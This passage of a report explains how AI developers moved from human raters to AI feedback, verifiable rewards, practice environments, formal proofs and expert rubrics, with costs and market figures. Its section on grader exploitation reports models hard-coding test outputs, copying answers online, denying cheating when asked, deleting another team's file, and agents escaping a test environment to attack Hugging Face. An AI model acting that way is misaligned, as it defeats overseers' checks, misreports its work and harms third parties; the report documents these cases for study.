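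In March 2026, Wu tested how well raters know their own preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. They noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first found it with photographs of faces. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

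The experiment mainly shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why the rater chose an answer. It doesn't show that 91 percent of ratings are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices when the swap happened and could no longer see the two answers side by side. Some wrote justifications that fit their original choice, so they may have half remembered it. The more important result for training is that the participants' choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

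Wu also trained reward models on the same dataset, which Anthropic had published, after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10 percent lowered a small model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a developer would probably not notice. But the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed, or 33 percent for a larger model. Reversing labels on close pairs, where raters would probably make most of their mistakes, did far more damage than reversing them on easy ones. The true tolerance for error is hard to infer from these results because the labels Wu treated as clean already contained the original raters' mistakes.

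Model judges have different weaknesses. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when Wu argued for the rejected answer, the median model switched to it 91 percent of the time. A program that collects labels queries the model once, without arguing, so this weakness matters less for training than for a judge that people can talk to.

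Automation can also spread one mistake across a whole dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### The mix in 2025 and 2026

The experiments with Constitutional AI and RLAIF used models that are now several generations old. Since then, AI feedback has spread beyond preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it came to be used to evaluate models and to grade answers against written rubrics. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that improve themselves, describes feedback as increasingly automated, with signals from models and task results supplementing human guidance.

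Human ratings are still used, though. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company hires crowd workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also trains the model toward the values in a published constitution. Anthropic's description of this work doesn't give the number of human ratings or the share of feedback that comes from models, so we can't tell whether people now supply most of the ratings, a small sample for checking, or something in between.

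### The verdict on preference ratings

Human ratings are no longer a bottleneck for summaries, everyday conversation and plainly harmful requests. Models trained on AI labels did as well as models trained on human ones, at less than a tenth of the labeling cost. This does not seem to depend on a large stock of earlier ratings, since the versions of PaLM 2 that Lee and colleagues used as judges had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's continued use of crowd workers suggests that human ratings are still worth paying for, but not that their supply limits progress.

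Choosing the principles still takes human judgment. Bai and colleagues chose theirs informally for research and thought a wider group of people should revise them. People also still have to evaluate the trained model, as they did in both sets of experiments. Lee and colleagues wanted carefully trained human experts to remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where biased evaluations could do serious harm. The shortage in these fields is now of people qualified to compare answers, rather than people willing to do it.

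## Automatic checks in place of human graders

Developers don't need to pay a qualified person to compare answers in fields where a program can tell a good answer from a bad one. The program can compare a model's answer to a math problem with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or check every step of a formal proof. The program's score is called a verifiable reward, and developers have used these rewards since about 2024 to train models to reason.

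The method also addresses a shortage of worked solutions. Developers used to teach models step-by-step reasoning by having them imitate solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this approach is hard to scale and limits the model to the level of its human examples. The argument is too vague to score as a forecast, but DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn without the examples.

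### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Training with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a question and have it write several answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run a program that scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. Work out how much better or worse each answer did than the others. This number is the answer's advantage.
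4. Adjust the parameters to make every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Step 3 is needed because a score of 1 means little on a question that the model nearly always gets right. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the first will do, and this second model is usually about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second model and used the average score of the group instead. The result is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is

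Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose that the model writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so

correct answer: (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29

wrong answer: (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77

The three increases and five decreases cancel out. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would get +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

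GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model, much as RLHF does. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a bad step also becomes more likely if the answer happens to end correctly.

The 2024 experiments still used a trained reward model for scoring. They raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

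### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without human solutions

For its next reasoning model, DeepSeek replaced the reward model with programs, because it had found that models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning learn to exploit a reward model's errors. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and skipped fine-tuning on examples. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program judged accuracy by comparing the final answer with the answer key or by running the code on test cases. The format part required only that the reasoning appear between a pair of markers, so neither part assessed how the model reasoned.

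The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school mathematicians in the United States. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question, the model scored 86.7 percent. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

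DeepSeek still needed people to supply questions and a way to check the answers. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek reports that this was 1.6 passes over the training set, which implies about 208,000 questions. Each answer key or set of tests was therefore used to grade about 26 answers, and nobody had to read any of them. The base model had also learned from human text that presumably included many worked solutions, so it had probably learned some of the methods it used in the run before the run began.

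R1-Zero was hard to use. Its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Run reinforcement learning with the programs as graders, plus a reward for keeping to one language. That reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.
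3. Have the model write many answers, keep the best, add material on subjects other than reasoning, and fine-tune on the result, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
4. Run reinforcement learning again, with programs grading the reasoning tasks and reward models grading everything else.

The programs could not measure whether a person could follow the reasoning, so a correct answer got the same accuracy score either way. The examples in stage 1 made up for this.

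In stage 4, DeepSeek relied on RLHF and AI feedback. It used an earlier DeepSeek model to compare the answers in the 66,000 pairs on which it trained the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek used these preference scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model being trained began to exploit them when they were used for more steps. Programs could grade millions of answers without this problem, but they could check only some of what users want.

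### Tasks that a model sets for itself

When grading is automatic, the next scarce input is questions with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues describe two methods from 2025 that have the model write its own questions. Absolute Zero generates reasoning tasks and verifies them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger to pose problems and a Solver to answer them.

Code allows automatic checking because running a program is easy even when predicting its output is hard. A model can write a short program, choose an input, and try to predict the output. Running the program then gives the right answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

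Such a system still depends on a pretrained model that can already write programs, the software that runs them, and its designers' rules about what counts as a valid task. Running a program also shows only what the program does. It can't establish whether a drug works or a contract is enforceable, and a model that sets its own problems has no obvious way to find out.

Developers of coding models rely more on existing human work and get more realistic tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes two automated pipelines. SWE-rebench starts from 450,000 changes that programmers made to public software projects. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before it and passes after it, and if the change meets other conditions, such as having a clear description of the problem. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent of the original changes. SWE-smith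 avoids this low yield by having a model insert bugs into working code, then keeping the bugs that break at least one existing test. Both pipelines run without human graders, but programmers had to write the software and its tests first.

### Practice environments

Most jobs involve more than answering a question, so developers also train models in practice environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can take actions such as clicking, typing or running code. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of a travel website, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader would check which listing the model picked.

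Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell environments to them, for a newsletter from Epoch AI. They describe a market that has grown quickly and mostly in private:

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
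| A contract with one lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

Labs use the environments mainly for reinforcement learning. Some also fine-tune on the successful attempts, which is easier for labs that lack a large reinforcement learning system. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, perhaps to push prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers, spends more in total and is building its own team.

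The GRPO formula shows why a task has to be hard but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is only 28 percent in a group of 16 attempts, but 73 percent in a group of 64. Developers can therefore use harder tasks if they run more attempts per task. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time, so developers keep needing new ones.

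The main operational difficulty is keeping quality up while producing more tasks, according to Barber and Denain. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Contractors may secretly use a language model to write the tasks, and many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Mistakes are expensive because, by one startup's estimate, a lab spends about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, more than the task itself usually costs.

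Demand is also moving away from the tasks that are easiest to check. Interviewees thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the market, partly because mathematical skill transfers less well to other work. They expected growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and in longer tasks that involve several programs.

### Computer-checked mathematics

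Mathematics has the strictest automatic checks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The elegance or confidence of an argument doesn't affect the result. A model can try millions of proofs this way without anyone having to read the failed ones.

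In 2026, automatic checks made it possible to verify proofs that people had struggled to check by hand. In September, Anthropic's Claude finished a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days and turned 129 pages into 13 million lines of code, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is far longer. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list of these building blocks is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million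 lines of Lean in 24 days.

Formalization had not moved this fast before. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize four of the major theorems behind the classification between January and August. One of them, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalize. In early September the team still thought formalizing the full classification was a very long way off, but Axiom released a full formalization less than two months later.

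Most of the problems the checking found were small, such as typos or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 places where it had to depart significantly from the published argument. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and the agents found a counterexample. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the field, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap, building on work Solomon published in 1976.

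A person reading the finished proof at one line per second, day and night, would need over 16 months. No human referee could check it, so here a program has surpassed human graders as well as replaced them.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The statement of the classification is short, as van Doorn (2019) showed in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*: every finite simple group belongs to one of the families on the list or is one of 26 exceptions. But each of those terms needs a definition, and the kernel checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions. If someone defined "simple" so that no group qualified, the theorem would be true and worthless, and Lean would accept it. Van Doorn also added an axiom that let him leave out all the proofs, which was fine because he only wanted to write down the statement. The same axiom would let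 a careless or dishonest author "prove" anything, so a reviewer has to check the axioms as well.

This is far less reading than 43 million lines, but it requires an expert. The Tsinghua team lists faithfulness to the original papers among its main technical difficulties, and its system pauses for human input on doubtful cases. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and gave the agents a plan of the proof to start from.

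A proof checker also doesn't measure a theorem's importance. Lean accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of the classification. Before any agent started work, mathematicians had decided that the classification was worth checking because many other results depend on it.

### How models exploit graders

Most automatic graders are much weaker than Lean. A unit test checks a program on only a few inputs, so a model can pass without doing the job, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent."

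GRPO reinforces cheating that passes the check. Suppose that in the example above, one of the three passing answers was a cheat and the other seven attempts were honest. All three passing answers get +1.29, but five of the honest attempts failed, so the honest attempts' average advantage is (2 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77)/7, or about −0.18. Training makes cheating more likely and honest attempts slightly less likely, and this continues for as long as cheating passes more often than honest work does.

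Opportunities to cheat on automatic checks are often mundane. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, asks agents to fix old bugs in public software. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that newer versions of the software contain the fixes, so an agent that can reach them can copy the answer. When NIST examined older models on a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used solutions from the internet in three cases and o3 had in one.

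More capable models still cheat. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most of the models did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark.

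The best current comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It tests each model several times on each of 25 ordinary work scenarios and counts how often the agent cheats. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing an obvious boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and did so by deleting a file another team was using.

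| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates are very uncertain (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of the best few models means little. But the gap between 1 percent and 50 percent is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, and the newer Claude and Gemini models in the table cheat less than the older ones, so developers can evidently reduce the problem a great deal. These rates are for finished models, though. A model partway through training may find many more cheats, which its developer then has to notice and block.

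Low cheating rates in single agents may also not hold in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94 percent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

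Detecting cheating can be partly automated. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares detection methods in programming tasks and finds that a model judge works very well in clear cases, while extra hidden tests add little. Efroni is more skeptical of both model judges and human inspection, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but somebody still has to think of the others. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right.

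### Work that no program can check

Even a grader that nobody can cheat measures only part of what people want. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task pass the tests, but some are better designed than others. The tests don't measure this difference, which matters to programmers who later have to maintain the code.

In office work, a program can check whether the model filed an expense report or whether a spreadsheet total matches a reference, but it can't check whether a set of slides is persuasive, a legal memo covers the right risks, or a research plan is worth funding. These tasks have no answer key because experts judge each piece of work on its merits, and two good pieces may have little in common. Developers can turn some of that judgment into a rubric for a model judge to apply, but they then depend on the expert who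 wrote the rubric.

Other results can be checked in principle, but too late to be useful for training. A clinical trial will show whether a drug works, and a few years of sales will show whether a business plan was sound. GRPO needs a score for each of several attempts at the same task, and developers can rarely get those scores from real-world outcomes at a price they would pay.

### The verdict on checkable tasks

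The shortage of human graders is no longer a bottleneck for mathematics with known answers, formal proofs, and code with good tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made large gains from reinforcement learning that used no human ratings or solutions. In formal mathematics, programs now check work that no person could check. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI's flagship models improved for about 18 months through post-training alone.

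The shortage moved to tasks and the graders that come with them. Barber and Denain call creating good ones a key bottleneck. Labs have trouble buying tasks whose graders give a high score only when the model has done the work, and the people who can write those need to know both the subject and the ways a model might cheat. Tasks are expensive for something that developers buy in the thousands, but money does not seem to be the constraint. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

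## Expert-written rubrics and the market for expert work

Much professional work has no answer key, but an expert can often list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each item. A language model can then check every answer in a training run against the rubric, so the expert writes one rubric per task instead of grading every answer.

Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. The most detailed consist of yes-or-no items, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something, not how well.

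### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to score answers in reinforcement learning. For a question with k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if a model judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

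One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) for a full correction. The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on a simplified version of the rubric, with the weights the team used in training. Answer A includes the calculation and recommends giving all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

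| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 4.3 in total | 1.7/4.3 = 0.40 | 2.6/4.3 = 0.60 |

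Training would rightly favor B. But A still scores 0.40 for advice that could harm the patient, because its correct arithmetic partly makes up for the wrong dose. If the model's other attempts scored even lower, GRPO would make A more likely. One remedy is to require answers to cover a minimum number of criteria, as the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) does.

Partial credit also helps GRPO, which needs the scores within a group to differ. When every attempt fails, a graded reward can still score the better ones higher. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Scores differed within 6.5 percent of the groups with a pass-or-fail reward, and within 44 percent with a reward that combined a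 rubric and a graded measure of the search results.

### HealthBench

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, typically with 11 criteria each. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the 48,562 criteria, or about 185 per physician. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds points for something an answer should do or subtracts them for something it should avoid. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 cover critical behavior that comes up repeatedly, such as referring someone to emergency care. Several physicians validated each of these 34.

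Other researchers can reuse these criteria without asking the physicians to grade anything. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers submitted HealthBench's questions to Google and collected 3,474 AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked the summaries against 41,180 of the criteria, one at a time. A physician spending one minute on each criterion would have needed almost 700 hours. HealthBench also includes 60,896 physician grades of model answers, which help researchers test how well a model grades.

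The criteria can also be made more general. *Health-SCORE* (2026) started with the criteria from the most challenging of HealthBench's seven themes, grouped those with similar meanings, and revised the groups with help from experts. This produced 29 general criteria for use as training rewards.

### What training on rubrics gained

In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions, with rubrics written by GPT-4o. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a plain judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10.

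They then trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare the physicians' rubrics with model-written ones.

| What the judge had to go on in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
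| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics were about as useful as the physicians', but only when the model had a reference answer. An expert could therefore contribute one good answer instead of a full rubric. The model fine-tuned to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4 percent, so such answers seem more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate.

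The exact weights mattered less than the range of criteria. In another test, a rubric with only the essential criteria gave 34.9 percent, the full rubric gave 37.2 percent, and the full rubric without importance labels gave 38.8 percent. The best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating instead of using the weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

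GPT-4o-mini, a small model, served as judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. That can't explain all of it, because rubric training on science questions also brought a 7 percent relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells expert data, but their finding that a model can write rubrics as well as physicians goes against the company's commercial interest.

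### What developers pay for expert work

Several companies now recruit professionals to write rubrics, reference answers and practice environments for AI developers. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting platform for engineers, is the fastest-growing. It had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

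Mercor's revenue over six months was 70 percent higher than in all of 2025. The 2025 total was therefore about $361 million, and Mercor was earning revenue at 3.4 times that pace. The research firm Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive (Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). A year earlier, investors had valued it at $10 billion.

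*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) puts the contractors' share of revenue at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person per day.

Its rivals are also large. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* gives annual revenue of about $1.5 billion for Scale AI, $1.2 billion for Surge AI and $300 million for micro1, though the figures are from different dates. Handshake, which started as a job site for graduates, has increased its annualized AI training revenue from $550 million to almost $1 billion, as Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

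Recruiters have advertised pay of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The top rate for attorneys is about 55 times the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to calculate the cost of their raters' time. Experts now make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work.

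虎嗅网 reports that data companies have advertised for chefs, private detectives and police sergeants, and that one job required the ability to explain the humor of young North American teenagers in clear, logical language.

### Small next to compute, or larger?

The blogger willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that AI developers spend about $7 billion a year with all data vendors combined. OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. On these figures, the whole vendor market is about a fifth the size of OpenAI's 2026 training budget. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to compute over several years, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

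Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion for 2024, that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute. But they compared the revenue of the major labeling companies with the cost of the final training runs for six leading models. Their compute figure leaves out the experiments before a final run, which can use a great deal of compute, and the cost of building data centers. Their labeling figure also includes work for customers unconnected to those six models.

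Total budgets are the better guide to whether developers can afford more expert work. OpenAI plans to increase its training budget by $33 billion from 2026 to 2027, more than four times what willdepue estimates the whole industry pays vendors. Developers could pay for twice as many expert hours if they thought those would help more than the extra compute. Either they don't expect this, or they can't find enough good work to buy.

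### Lasting scarcity or a one-time transfer

Rising spending could mean that expert work is still scarce and will remain scarce. It could also mean that developers are paying experts to put their knowledge into rubrics and environments once, and will need them much less afterward.

The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models learn far less efficiently than people, which is a reason to expect lasting demand for expert work. He estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Models still learn inefficiently after pretraining, so hundreds of experts have to write examples and rubrics for each new skill, even one as ordinary as polishing a Word document. Willdepue adds that data can become more valuable as models improve, because learning the last 1 percent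 of a job may allow a model to replace a worker rather than assist one. He expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

Foody also argues that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor and its rivals profit if investors and customers believe this, and their valuations depend on it. Their revenue shows that developers are buying expert work now, but it doesn't show how long they will continue.

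The experiment at Vanguard shows what a one-time transfer looks like:

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained what made each one good or bad.
2. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria.
3. They checked that a model judge using the rubric agreed with expert grades it had not seen.
4. The judge scored the rewrites throughout training, with no further help from the experts.

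The training set had 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so the judge applied those 100 expert assessments to about 630,000 new cases. The trained model improved on pass-or-fail training by up to 6 percent on a measure of whether the right passage appeared among the top three search results. This is weaker evidence for specialist fields than it seems, because the researchers had finance in mind but used general factual questions, and part of the reward came from checking the results against known answers. They describe expert time as scarce, which is why they wanted to use so little of it.

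Dwarkesh's own argument also partly supports this reading. A developer pays once to teach a model a skill, which the model can then use in billions of conversations. Rivals can copy much of that skill by training on the model's public output, without hiring their own experts.

Total spending can't distinguish between the two readings, as the invented numbers below show.

| | First year | Second year |
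|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expert hours per task | 10 | 1 |
| Total expert hours | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost per task | $1,000 | $100 |

If each task takes one-tenth as much expert time but there are 20 times as many tasks, total expert hours double. At the same hourly rate, a vendor would report a boom even though a developer would pay 90 percent less per task.

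Future sales depend on how long a task stays useful. If developers need 100,000 tasks in total and each stays useful forever, they will buy the remaining 79,000 in about four years, and sales will then stop. If a fifth of those 100,000 tasks become too easy each year, developers will have to buy 20,000 replacements a year to maintain the total.

Tasks seem to become less useful once models can solve them. Some labs want rubrics only for problems that their models can't yet solve, so contractors spend much of their time looking for requests that make a model fail. One worker trying to do this with inventory dashboards told 虎嗅网 that it sounded easy but was really hard. Rubrics also don't always carry over to new settings. ClinConsensus, a Chinese project, appeared when HealthBench was already public, but it still used 75,000 physician-curated criteria of its own for 2,500 local cases.

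Conditions for workers suggest that many kinds of expertise are not scarce, though. Almost all of the more than 30 workers interviewed for the 虎嗅网 article said that, as projects went on, requirements grew, deadlines got shorter and pay fell. A former content marketer's second rubric-writing project was much like her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail. Mercor says its network includes more than five million experts, more than 160 times the number it was paying each day in August. A company short of qualified people would normally have to raise pay, but Mercor has evidently been able to cut it in a weak market for white-collar jobs.

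Shorter deadlines may also make the savings in expert time look larger than they are. A retail expert's time limit per task was cut from 8 hours to 5, then to 3.5. She began turning off the monitoring software and asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. The developer that bought those tasks was paying for human expertise, but some of the expertise came from chatbots.

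The evidence fits a series of one-time transfers better than either reading alone. Developers don't need to keep buying the same knowledge, but they keep needing knowledge their models lack. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone. To tell whether the series is nearing its end, we would need to know whether developers spend less in fields they have already covered, but they don't publish spending by field.

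### The verdict on expert work

The bottleneck has moved to rarer skills. Zhu and Kang predicted that high-quality human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continued, but they gave no date or quantity, so we can't score their forecast. willdepue forecast spending of $100 billion a year by 2030, which we can check then, but high spending alone would not show that expert work was limiting progress.

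High hourly rates are only moderate evidence of scarcity, because a lawyer who charges clients $400 an hour will want about the same from an AI developer. Falling pay on routine projects suggests that ordinary professional knowledge is not scarce, since many people have it and are willing to sell it. It is harder to find people who can spot what a leading model still gets wrong in their field and write down the standard it failed to meet, and fewer people can do this as models improve.

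## Computing power

Most substitutions so far have used computing power to make up for something scarcer, such as labels, text or people's time. They work only while developers can get enough computing power, and researchers have repeatedly predicted that getting enough would become too expensive or physically impossible.

### Forecasts of a compute ceiling

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) cited this estimate in *Green AI* and worried that the cost was making it hard for academics and students to take part in the research. OpenAI's estimate did not forecast a limit, but growth this fast could not last. Another six years at that pace would have taken the largest runs from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to nearly 10^29 FLOP in 2026. The largest pretraining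 runs that Mohri and colleagues cite used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Growth therefore slowed a great deal, to roughly 3.4-fold a year, but models kept improving.

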